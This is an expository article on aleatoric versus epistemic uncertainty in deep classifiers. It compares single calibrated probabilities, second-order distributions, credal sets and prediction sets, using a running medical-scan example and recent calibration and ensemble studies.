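# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in deep classifiers, and the case for set-valued predictions

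## Two kinds of uncertainty in a classifier's prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object, a film review as "positive" or "negative", or a medical scan as "disease" or "no disease". Deep classifiers do this with neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the weights, often millions) are set by training on labelled examples. The network normally outputs a probability for every class.

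A classifier may give a disease probability of 0.5 for two different reasons. The scan may be ambiguous, so that half the patients with similar scans have the disease. Or the training examples may have included almost no similar scans, in which case the 0.5 carries little information. The first kind of uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, is called aleatoric (from *alea*, Latin for dice), and the second, which comes from missing knowledge, is called epistemic (from the Greek for knowledge). The output is the same in both cases, and researchers disagree about whether a classifier should report something else and, if so, what.

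### How a network arrives at a probability

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and these can be any numbers at all, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. With two classes, only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 0.5 each, and a gap of 2.2 gives roughly 0.9 and 0.1. Because the probabilities add up to one for every image, the formula cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

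The network's outputs $p_1, \dots, p_K$ have the form of probabilities, and the training loss, cross-entropy, is the reason to interpret them as probabilities. For an example with correct class $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$, which is small if the network gave the correct class a high probability and very large if it gave it almost none. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small. Suppose the true class probabilities for some input are $q_1, \dots, q_K$, meaning the frequencies of the classes among endless cases with that same input. The expected loss for that input is $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, which is smallest exactly when $p = q$.

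Average log loss is lowest when the network's output equals the true frequency of the disease among scans it can't tell apart. If 100 scans look identical to the network and 70 come from patients with the disease, an output of 0.7 for all of them gives an average loss of 0.88 per scan (with logarithms to base 2). An output of 0.5 gives 1.00, and an output of 0.9 gives 1.10 because the loss on the 30 healthy patients becomes so large.

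This argument needs unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit it. In real training sets, most scans appear only once, with a single label, so the network has to estimate the probability from similar scans. *SIPTA Summer School* (Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale, 2026), a set of lecture slides, notes that losses of this type should in theory produce probabilities that match observed frequencies, then shows networks whose probabilities do not match them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a survey that much later work builds on, shows a well-regarded image network misclassifying ordinary test photographs, labeling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and another "stone wall" with 88%.

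### Chance and ignorance

With $q$ in hand, the two kinds of uncertainty have short definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if one knew the true class probabilities for the input. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what those probabilities are, due to lack of knowledge. Total uncertainty is everything together. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the contrast with a coin and a dictionary. Will the coin land heads or tails? Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles the second question and nothing comparable settles the first. (It means head.)

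The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is much older than machine learning. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find both in Blaise Pascal, who worked with Pierre de Fermat on how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance and shortly afterwards framed belief in God as a wager. The game is uncertain because it can turn out differently each time someone plays it, whereas God either exists or does not, and the person betting just doesn't know which.

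Nearly two centuries later, the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson gave the two ideas separate names in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837). He used *chance* for a property of the event itself, and *probability* for something that depends on knowledge and can differ from one person to the next. His example was a coin that nobody has tossed yet. Its two sides are very unlikely to have exactly equal chances, since no coin is perfectly made. But a person who knows nothing about how this one is made has no reason to prefer either side, and has to give heads a probability of 1/2, which for Poisson represented "complete perplexity". Seeing the results of many tosses changes this probability but not the chance. Later mathematicians stopped using these terms, according to *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018). It also quotes an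 1854 complaint by the Russian mathematician August Davidov that confusion between the two was holding back practical medicine.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern use of "aleatoric" and "epistemic" from the philosophy of probability to the modelling literature of the 1990s and 2000s, and then to machine learning. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) offered engineers a pragmatic test, in which an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possible way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric otherwise.

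*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) made the distinction familiar in deep learning. Kendall and Gal computed both kinds of uncertainty for every pixel of an image. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, they had the network predict its own noise level. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they repeatedly switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the output changed. When the task was to judge distance, aleatoric uncertainty was high for faraway objects, reflective surfaces and edges where one object hides another. Epistemic uncertainty was high for things that rarely appeared in the training images, such as people.

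Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data can explain away, and this became the standard description. But what counts as random depends on what the modeller has measured. Gruber and colleagues remark that a die roll is random to the players but would be predictable to anyone who had measured its starting position and every rotation. Similarly, if half the patients with a certain scan are ill, the uncertainty is aleatoric given the scan alone, but a blood test might remove it. Even Kendall and Gal allowed, on the conference poster for their paper, that more precise sensors can explain away aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that richer inputs reduce aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because they make the model harder to fit. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*,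 call the split a modelling convention. The definitions are also disputed. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that some epistemic uncertainty survives any amount of further training data, and the ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* sets out several conflicting definitions.

### Two scans, one probability

Suppose a hospital trains a deep ensemble of two networks. The networks in a deep ensemble have the same design and training data but different random starting weights. For scan A, both networks give a disease probability of 0.5. For scan B, one gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.1. Ensembles usually average their networks' predictions, which gives 0.5 for both scans.

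The natural interpretation is that scan A is ambiguous and that the training data did not determine how to classify scans like scan B. However, networks with the same design and training set can make the same mistake, so their agreement on 0.5 is evidence that 0.5 is about right, but far from proof.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the textbook example of the same problem, using two coins. We know that one coin is fair, but we know nothing about the other, so we treat all values of its probability of heads, $\alpha$, between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Averaging over these values gives the unknown coin a probability of heads of $\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the same as the fair coin. They describe the epistemic uncertainty as having been "averaged out."

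The usual yardstick for the amount of uncertainty in a distribution is entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two classes has 1 bit, and an even split between four classes has 2 bits. A 0.9 to 0.1 split has 0.47 bits. The entropy of the averaged prediction, the common measure of total uncertainty, is therefore 1 bit for both scan A and scan B. Each network's individual prediction is less uncertain for scan B, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, but the two predictions favour opposite classes.

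### When the data change

We have assumed so far that new scans come from the same source as the training scans, but often they don't. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

Suppose the hospital trained its networks on adults photographed by one make of scanner, then replaces the scanner without retraining them. The patients and the disease are the same, but the new machine renders soft tissue a little brighter, so a shade of grey that used to go with illness now appears in healthy people. Or suppose the hospital opens a children's ward, which changes both the anatomy in the scans and the frequency of the disease. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from an entirely unfamiliar source, such as a knee scan sent by accident to a network for lungs. Softmax will still give the knee a probability of lung disease, which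 may well be high.

Distribution shift is also where epistemic uncertainty should be useful, since an input far from the training data is the clearest case of missing knowledge. Kendall and Gal tested this by training a network to label the pixels of road scenes and then running it on photographs of indoor rooms. Their epistemic measure (the variance of the scores, in thousandths) rose almost ninefold, from 1.36 to 11.8. Their aleatoric measure, an entropy, rose much less, from 0.111 to 0.264, but it still more than doubled, so their conclusion that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data is too strong. The size of the training set had a smaller effect. On familiar data, the epistemic measure was 1.96 when the network was trained on a quarter of the road scenes and 1.36 when it was trained on all of them, while the aleatoric measure hardly differed (0.106 and 0.111).

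One experiment with one pair of datasets does not show how well this works in general. A deeper problem is that the source of the data may change. Many tosses of a coin reveal its bias, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider a case where someone may swap the coin between tosses. If such a change is possible at any moment, estimates of uncertainty become as unreliable as the predictions. Gruber and colleagues complain that research on measuring uncertainty had largely ignored how data are generated and how they change after training.

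### Four things a classifier could report

A classifier could output any of four things for a scan.

- **One probability distribution over the classes**, also called a precise prediction. This is what softmax produces, and what the averaged ensemble produces.
- **A second-order distribution**, which is a probability distribution over the possible class probabilities. It attaches a weight to each candidate value of $q$.
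- **A credal set**, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, all regarded as plausible, with no weights on them. ("Convex" means that the set also contains every mixture of its members.) The smallest and largest probability that any member gives to an event are the event's lower and upper probability.
- **A prediction set**, which is a set of labels in place of a single label. The designer usually chooses the rule so that the set contains the true label at some target rate, say 90% of the time.

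| Output | Scan A | Scan B |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution | disease 0.5, no disease 0.5 | disease 0.5, no disease 0.5 |
| Second-order distribution | all the weight on a disease probability of 0.5 | half the weight on 0.9, half on 0.1 |
| Credal set | the single value 0.5 | every value from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Prediction set | {disease, no disease} | {disease, no disease} |

The same two networks can supply all four. Chau and colleagues stress that an ensemble is at first just a collection of distributions, and that no one has to weight its members. In their account, a second-order distribution describes how plausible each candidate is, while a credal set describes which candidates should be considered at all. Advocates of credal sets think that using weights, like reporting the single 0.5, assumes more knowledge than anyone has.

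"Set-valued prediction" can mean either a credal set, which contains probability distributions, or a prediction set, which contains labels. A credal set is correct if it contains the true class probabilities, which cannot be observed for an individual scan. A prediction set is correct if it contains the patient's actual condition, which a biopsy can check. The credal interval from 0.1 to 0.9 also shows that the networks disagree about scan B, whereas a 90% rule applied to the averaged probability would normally give {disease, no disease} for both scans and so would not distinguish them.

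### What the difference changes in practice

Doctors can often wait or ask somebody before acting on a scan, and then the source of the uncertainty can matter. It may not matter if they have to decide immediately from the scan alone. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesian statisticians often use this argument in favour of a single probability.

Suppose an untreated case of the disease does four units of harm and a needless treatment does one. Treatment then has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of disease is above 0.2, so at 0.5 the doctor treats both patients, with an expected harm of 0.5 units each. Now suppose a specialist can find out which network is right about scan B, and each is equally likely to be right. If 0.9 is correct, the doctor treats, and the expected harm is 0.1. If 0.1 is correct, the doctor doesn't treat, and the expected harm is 0.4. The average is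 0.25, half the expected harm without the specialist. If 0.5 is the true probability for scan A, the specialist can't improve on it, so a consultation wouldn't reduce that patient's expected harm.

The same goes for collecting data. Expert labels cost money, so a hospital would want the ones that improve the networks most. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling examples with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than labelling at random or choosing by entropy, which would rank scans A and B equally. Adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. More scans like B should bring the two networks' predictions closer together, while more scans like A would only confirm the 0.5.

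Even an experienced second reader can't do better than a coin flip on scan A using the same image. A different kind of test might help, because it changes the input. If no such test exists, the doctor has to accept the risk and choose based on how bad each possible mistake would be.

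## The case for a single calibrated probability distribution

A doctor who has to act on a scan immediately needs only one probability of disease. Suppose an ensemble of $M$ networks outputs the class probabilities $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$, and let $L(a,k)$ be the harm done by action $a$ when the true class is $k$. Network $m$'s probabilities give the action an expected harm of $\sum_k p^{(m)}_k L(a,k)$. Averaging this over the networks gives

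$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k p^{(m)}_k L(a,k) = \sum_k \bar p_k\, L(a,k),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the networks' predictions. The two sides are equal because expected harm is linear in the probabilities: it only multiplies them by fixed numbers and adds up the results. Every action therefore has the same expected harm whether the doctor works through all the networks or just uses their mean, and the best action is the same too.

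As before, an untreated case does four units of harm and a needless treatment does one. For scan B, the network that outputs 0.9 gives an expected harm of 3.6 without treatment and 0.1 with it. The network that outputs 0.1 gives 0.4 without treatment and 0.9 with it. The averages are 2.0 and 0.5, the same values that both networks give for scan A. The doctor should therefore treat both patients, and the networks' disagreement about scan B does not affect that decision.

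The result holds only for averages of probabilities. Some researchers average the raw scores instead, and *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) defines a deep ensemble this way. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to a class, averaging the probabilities gives 0.7, while averaging the scores and then applying softmax gives 0.75.

A single distribution also provides a measure of uncertainty suited to the decision. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) defines the uncertainty in a prediction as the expected loss of the best available action. This is the entropy if the task is to report probabilities under log loss, and the variance if the task is to guess a number under squared error. For our doctor it is the smaller of $4p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of disease. It peaks at 0.8 units when $p = 0.2$, whereas entropy peaks when $p = 0.5$.

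Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that the best action is best only according to the prediction. If the probabilities are wrong, the action may be bad, so the argument for a single distribution depends on having good probabilities.

### When the average is not enough

The linearity argument applies to a single choice made with no chance to learn more first. Consulting the specialist cut the expected harm from 0.5 to 0.25 for scan B but couldn't reduce it for scan A. The averaged prediction is the same for both scans, so the doctor can't use it to decide which patient to refer.

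Deferring to someone else is an exception only when its benefit depends on the source of the uncertainty. If passing on a scan has an expected harm of 0.3 units regardless of why the networks were unsure, it is just a third action, and the average is enough to choose among the three. But suppose the benefit does depend on the source, and the specialist's time counts as 0.1 units of harm. Referring scan B then brings the total to 0.35, which is below 0.5, while referring scan A brings it to 0.6, so the average is not enough to decide which scan to refer.

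Neither case is an argument against using probabilities. Bickford Smith and colleagues calculate the value of new data as the expected reduction in uncertainty, using probabilities throughout. The calculation needs probabilities for what the new data might be, as well as one for each class.

Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known chances over unknown ones even when the averages are equal, is a bigger challenge. Suppose there is also a mild drug that does 0.6 units of harm to everyone, ill or healthy. Full treatment has a lower average harm for both scans, at 0.5 units. But suppose the doctor uses the credal set for scan B, which contains every disease probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and judges each action by its worst expected result, a rule known as Gamma-maximin. The worst-case expected harm is 0.9 units for full treatment, 3.6 for no treatment and 0.6 for the mild drug, so the doctor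 gives the mild drug for scan B and full treatment for scan A. Defenders of a single distribution reply that this doctor accepts more expected harm to avoid an unknown chance, and philosophers disagree about whether that is rational.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

If a hospital is going to rely on one probability, it needs a way to check whether the probabilities are any good. A proper scoring rule is a scoring method under which forecasters expect the best score by reporting their true probabilities. Log loss, the usual training loss, is one. Another is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome:

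$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \left(p_k - \mathbf{1}[y = k]\right)^2$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y=k]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A perfect prediction scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong class scores 2.

In the earlier group of 100 identical-looking scans, 70 came from patients with the disease. An output of 0.7 gets an average Brier score of $0.7 \times 0.18 + 0.3 \times 0.98 = 0.42$. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.9 both get 0.50. In general, if the true frequency is $q$ and the output is $r$, the expected score is $2q(1-q) + 2(r-q)^2$. The first term is unavoidable, and the second is zero only when $r = q$.

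Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If we summed the absolute differences instead of their squares, an output of 0.7 would score 0.84 on average and an output of 1.0 would score 0.60, so the score would reward overstated confidence.

Log loss and the Brier score penalize confident mistakes differently. A network that gives the true class a probability of 0.01 has a Brier score of 1.96, close to the maximum, and a log loss of 6.6 bits. If that probability falls to 0.0001, the Brier score barely changes, but the log loss doubles.

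### Calibration and temperature scaling

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Formally, a classifier $f$ is calibrated if

$$P(Y = k \mid f(X) = p) = p_k$$

for every class $k$ and every prediction $p$ it makes. Researchers usually check something weaker. They look only at the most probable class, call its probability the confidence, and ask whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

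The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins $S_1, \dots, S_B$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the $N$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(S_b) - \text{conf}(S_b)\bigr|$$

If 600 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 but only 85% are right, and another 400 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 70% are right, the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$.

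Estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) depend on the choice of bin edges and can be substantially biased. For these reasons, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models used as judges, relies mainly on the Brier score and log loss and keeps ECE as a secondary check.

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to repair a badly calibrated network. It divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

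$$p = \text{softmax}(z / T)$$

An engineer chooses the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out labelled examples. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With two classes and $T = 2$, a score gap of 2.2 shrinks to 1.1, and a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too.

### Calibrated on average

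Calibration is a property of a population of predictions, so a classifier can be calibrated without using any information about individual patients. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that a model which outputs the base rate for every input is calibrated. If 30% of a hospital's patients have the disease, a network that outputs 0.3 for every scan has an ECE of zero. A much better network that correctly assigns a probability of 0.9 to a quarter of the patients and 0.1 to the rest also has an ECE of zero. The Brier score distinguishes the two networks, with 0.42 for the first and 0.18 for the second.

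Even a network with a good Brier score may be wrong about particular groups. Suppose it makes 200 predictions with 80% confidence, half for adults and half for children, and gets 95 right for the adults and 65 for the children. The 80% is correct overall (160 of 200), but too low for adults and too high for children. The hospital could check children separately, then children photographed on the old scanner, and so on, but the groups soon become too small for a meaningful frequency, and a single patient's outcome can't confirm or refute a probability of 0.8.

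Temperature scaling applies the same correction everywhere, so it can leave an ensemble overconfident far from the training data and underconfident close to it. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem and proposes an alternative with two numbers. One is an ordinary temperature applied to each network, and the other stretches or shrinks the differences between the networks' scores before averaging.

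Suppose two networks have score gaps of 4 and 0 in favour of disease. Their average probability is 0.74. Doubling their distance from the mean gap of 2 moves them to 6 and −2, and the average probability falls to 0.56. If both gaps had been 2, the probability would have stayed at 0.88. On six text classification tasks, the method reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. The output is still one distribution, so the method uses the networks' disagreement to improve a precise prediction but does not report that disagreement.

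### Calibration when the data change

Engineers fit the temperature on data like the training data, and it may not suit other data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) made this a central concern. They compared seven ways of producing probabilities on images, text and online advertisements. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each to two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). For the advertisements, where the task was to predict clicks, they replaced growing shares of the features with random ones. They fitted the temperatures on undistorted data and used ensembles of ten networks.

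| Median ECE on shifted data | Single network | With temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Advertisements | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

In this study, temperature scaling reduced the typical calibration error on the distorted images, by more than half for CIFAR-10, although people often cite the study as showing that the method fails under distribution shift. It did worse as the distortion grew. At the 75th percentile for CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.180 with temperature scaling and 0.110 for the ensemble. On the advertisements, temperature scaling was worse than no scaling. The ensemble's ECE there was also no better than the single network's, but its Brier score was better (0.366 against 0.385). Most of the benefit of ensembling came from the first five networks.

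The networks in that study are now old, and some newer ones behave differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three newer image classifiers and three older ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. The older networks tended to be overconfident, but the newer ones were underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038.

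Distribution shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which worsens calibration in an overconfident network and improves it in an underconfident one. On ImageNet-V2, a test set that other researchers later collected by the original procedure, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer networks' improvement came at least partly from two errors cancelling out rather than from robustness. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence that protected them. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016, but under the two strongest levels of distortion it raised the ECE of EVA, another newer network, by 0.018 and 0.034. When Hekler and colleagues retrained networks to classify skin lesions and distorted those images, ECE again rose with the error rate.

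Testing calibration on artificially distorted images is a poor substitute for testing it on images from a new scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks with natural shifts, including different mammography machines, tissue stains and locations. Classifiers built on foundation models (large networks trained on broad collections of data) were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. Ensembles of three classifiers also improved calibration on both.

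Scaling each network's temperature before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, but scaling the average often gave better calibration on familiar data. Adding unrelated texture images to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary examples, helped single networks but often made ensembles worse. A hospital therefore has to decide how much accuracy in its current probabilities to give up for more accurate probabilities after a change it can't foresee.

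Lehmann and colleagues report a much less encouraging result for satellite images. They trained a small classifier on top of each of 16 frozen pretrained networks. On clear images, average accuracy was 84% and average ECE was below 0.04. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 15% and the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, almost always because of overconfidence. Temperature scaling and ensembling did not prevent this. A final layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Abstaining when confidence was low didn't solve the problem either, because so many of the mistakes were made with high confidence.

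The two studies reach different conclusions about ensembles, probably because their ensembles were built differently. Roschewitz and colleagues combined classifiers drawn at random from a varied pool. The five members of each satellite ensemble shared one pretrained network and differed only in the last layer, so their predictions could not differ much. *Asymmetric Duos* describes a similar problem with networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, which tend to be too alike for ensembling to help much. The conclusions may also differ because heavy cloud changes images far more than a new scanner does.

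### Do ensembles do more than predict better?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a larger single network can provide the same benefits as an ensemble. On this view, getting better probabilities does not require ensemble members that disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

The Brier score of the averaged prediction equals the average of the members' scores minus the variance of their predictions, summed over the classes. Lower scores are better, so the averaged prediction always does at least as well as the members do on average. For scan B, one network scores 0.02 and the other 1.62, whichever condition the patient has. Their average is 0.82, but the averaged prediction of 0.5 scores 0.50. The difference of 0.32 is the variance, so the members' disagreement measures how much ensembling improves on their average score.

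Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a shifted version of it. They also tended to improve on the same images, as their gains over a single small network had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. Across many more networks, a model's performance on familiar data largely predicted its performance on shifted data, and ensembles followed the same trend as single networks.

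Ensembles disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. But the researchers also compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, and found nearly the same amount of disagreement on both. This suggests that disagreement added little information about unfamiliarity beyond the individual networks' own uncertainty.

Ovadia and colleagues, however, had found some evidence that their ensembles' advantage did not come only from size. When they doubled the number of filters in each layer of a single network, the wider network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong distortion. But doubling the filters gives roughly four times as many weights, while their ensemble had ten times as many, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of size. Abe and colleagues chose a single network whose performance matched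 the ensemble's, which is a fairer test of their claim but assumes that such a network can be found. They acknowledge that finding one is not always easy, and still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve predictions.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024), by two of the same researchers and a new co-author, gives a proof for regressors that combine many random features and train only the final weights. When each model has more features than there are training examples, an infinitely large ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance among the members then measures the effect of extra capacity, because it equals the expected squared change in a prediction from making the model infinitely wide. Under special assumptions about the features, this variance also matches a standard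 Bayesian measure of uncertainty. These models predict numbers and are much simpler than deep classifiers, so the proof supports the 2022 experiments but does not settle the matter for real networks.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, a 2025 position paper, argues instead that an ensemble averages exactly over a posterior distribution (the probabilities of the weights after seeing the data), provided that the starting assumptions are also determined by the data. On this interpretation, the ensemble's members represent a distribution over possible models. That alone doesn't make their disagreement a reliable sign of ignorance, because the posterior can be wrong if its assumptions are wrong.

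## The case for a distribution over probabilities

The value of sending scan B to a specialist depends on how likely each network is to be right. A second-order distribution includes these probabilities, which the averaged prediction leaves out, and Bayesian statistics provides a general method for calculating them.

Suppose a group of scans all look the same, and let $\theta$ be the probability that a patient in this group is ill. A doctor who knows nothing about $\theta$ might start with a prior distribution that treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If 7 of the first 10 patients turn out to be ill, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of that result, which is proportional to $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13.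 If 70 of 100 patients are ill, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.045. The observed frequency is 0.7 in both cases, but the smaller standard deviation reflects the larger number of patients.

A Bayesian neural network applies the same rule to its weights $w$, given the training data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

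Each setting of the weights gives a disease probability for a scan $x$, and the posterior gives the plausibility of that setting. Together they form a second-order distribution over the scan's disease probability. The integral on the right averages over this distribution to give one prediction.

The obstacle is computing $p(D)$, which requires summing $p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$ over every setting of the weights. With a million weights and only ten values allowed for each, there would be $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ settings, and each would need a pass through the training data. The coin-like example has a simple formula for the answer, but deep networks don't. Ordinary training avoids the sum by looking for a single good setting. As Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) point out in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, minimizing a loss with a penalty on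 large weights amounts to finding the peak of the posterior and discarding the rest.

### Approximating the posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a long random walk through the possible weight settings. The walk visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability, so an engineer can save some of the settings along the way and average their predictions. The method requires no assumptions about the posterior's shape and becomes exact if the walk is long enough, but it is usually too slow for large networks. Gillis and Trappenberg describe one set of very thorough runs as a gold standard and report that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from it.

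Variational inference turns the problem into one of curve fitting. The engineer picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, typically with an independent bell curve for each weight, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. "Closest" here means having the smallest KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It can be rewritten as

$$\text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(D \mid w)\big] + \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big) + \log p(D).$$

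The troublesome $p(D)$ now appears only in the last term, which is the same for every $q$, so we can drop that term during training. The remaining objective is the ordinary log loss, averaged over random draws of the weights, plus a penalty for moving $q$ away from the prior.

Each weight now has a mean and a width to train, which doubles the number of adjustable values. To classify a scan, the computer draws a set of weights, runs the network, and repeats. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, used 30 draws per image to grade photographs of retinas. The main weakness is that independent bell curves can't represent weights that have to change together, or several good solutions that lie far apart.

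Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally leave every unit on after training. In the Monte Carlo version, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, engineers keep switching units off at random during classification, run each scan through the network many times, and treat the outputs as draws from an approximate posterior. Training takes no more computation than for any other network with dropout, but classifying a scan with 30 passes takes about 30 times as much as with one. The spread of the outputs also depends on the share of units switched off, which the engineer chooses.

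### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble needs no explicit prior and no random draws when it classifies, but it requires training and running $M$ networks. Because the networks start from different weights, they can reach quite different solutions, which a bell curve around a single solution would not cover. Gillis and Trappenberg associate this variety with the strongest estimates of uncertainty.

It isn't obvious why disagreement among networks that differ only in their random seed should measure ignorance. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, try to explain it using the bootstrap, a classical statistical method that repeatedly reweights the training examples at random and refits the model. They prove that, under standard conditions, disagreement among the refitted models approaches the usual Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty as the dataset grows. Both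 shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

Jain and Bates then divide the disagreement among bootstrapped models into what comes from changing the data and what comes from random starts and shuffling. In their experiments with deep networks, most of the disagreement came from the randomness of training, which an ordinary ensemble also captured, and they conclude that this is why ensembles work.

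The proof assumes that each dataset has one best setting of the weights and that training finds it. Random starts would then make no difference, and the members of an ensemble would agree however few examples they were trained on. In the experiments, however, random starts made most of the difference. The proof therefore doesn't describe the conditions in which ensembles are useful, and the case for reading their disagreement as Bayesian uncertainty is mostly empirical.

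### Splitting the total in two

Once there are several predictions for a scan, from any of these methods, one can divide the total uncertainty. Let $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ be the predictions and $\bar p$ their average. The entropy of the average is

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log_2 \bar p_k = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p^{(m)}_k \log_2 \bar p_k,$$

because $\bar p_k$ is itself the average of the $p^{(m)}_k$. Subtracting the average entropy of the members leaves

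$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p^{(m)}_k \log_2 \frac{p^{(m)}_k}{\bar p_k}.$$

The right-hand side is the average KL divergence of the members from their mean. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the members agree. Its name is mutual information, and the usual reading of the equation is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{mutual information}}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

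although researchers dispute whether the two terms really isolate what their labels promise.

The average member entropy is 1 bit for scan A and 0.469 bits for scan B, so the splits are $1 = 1 + 0$ and $1 = 0.469 + 0.531$. Mutual information is the expected drop in entropy from finding out which network is right, and the specialist provided exactly this information.

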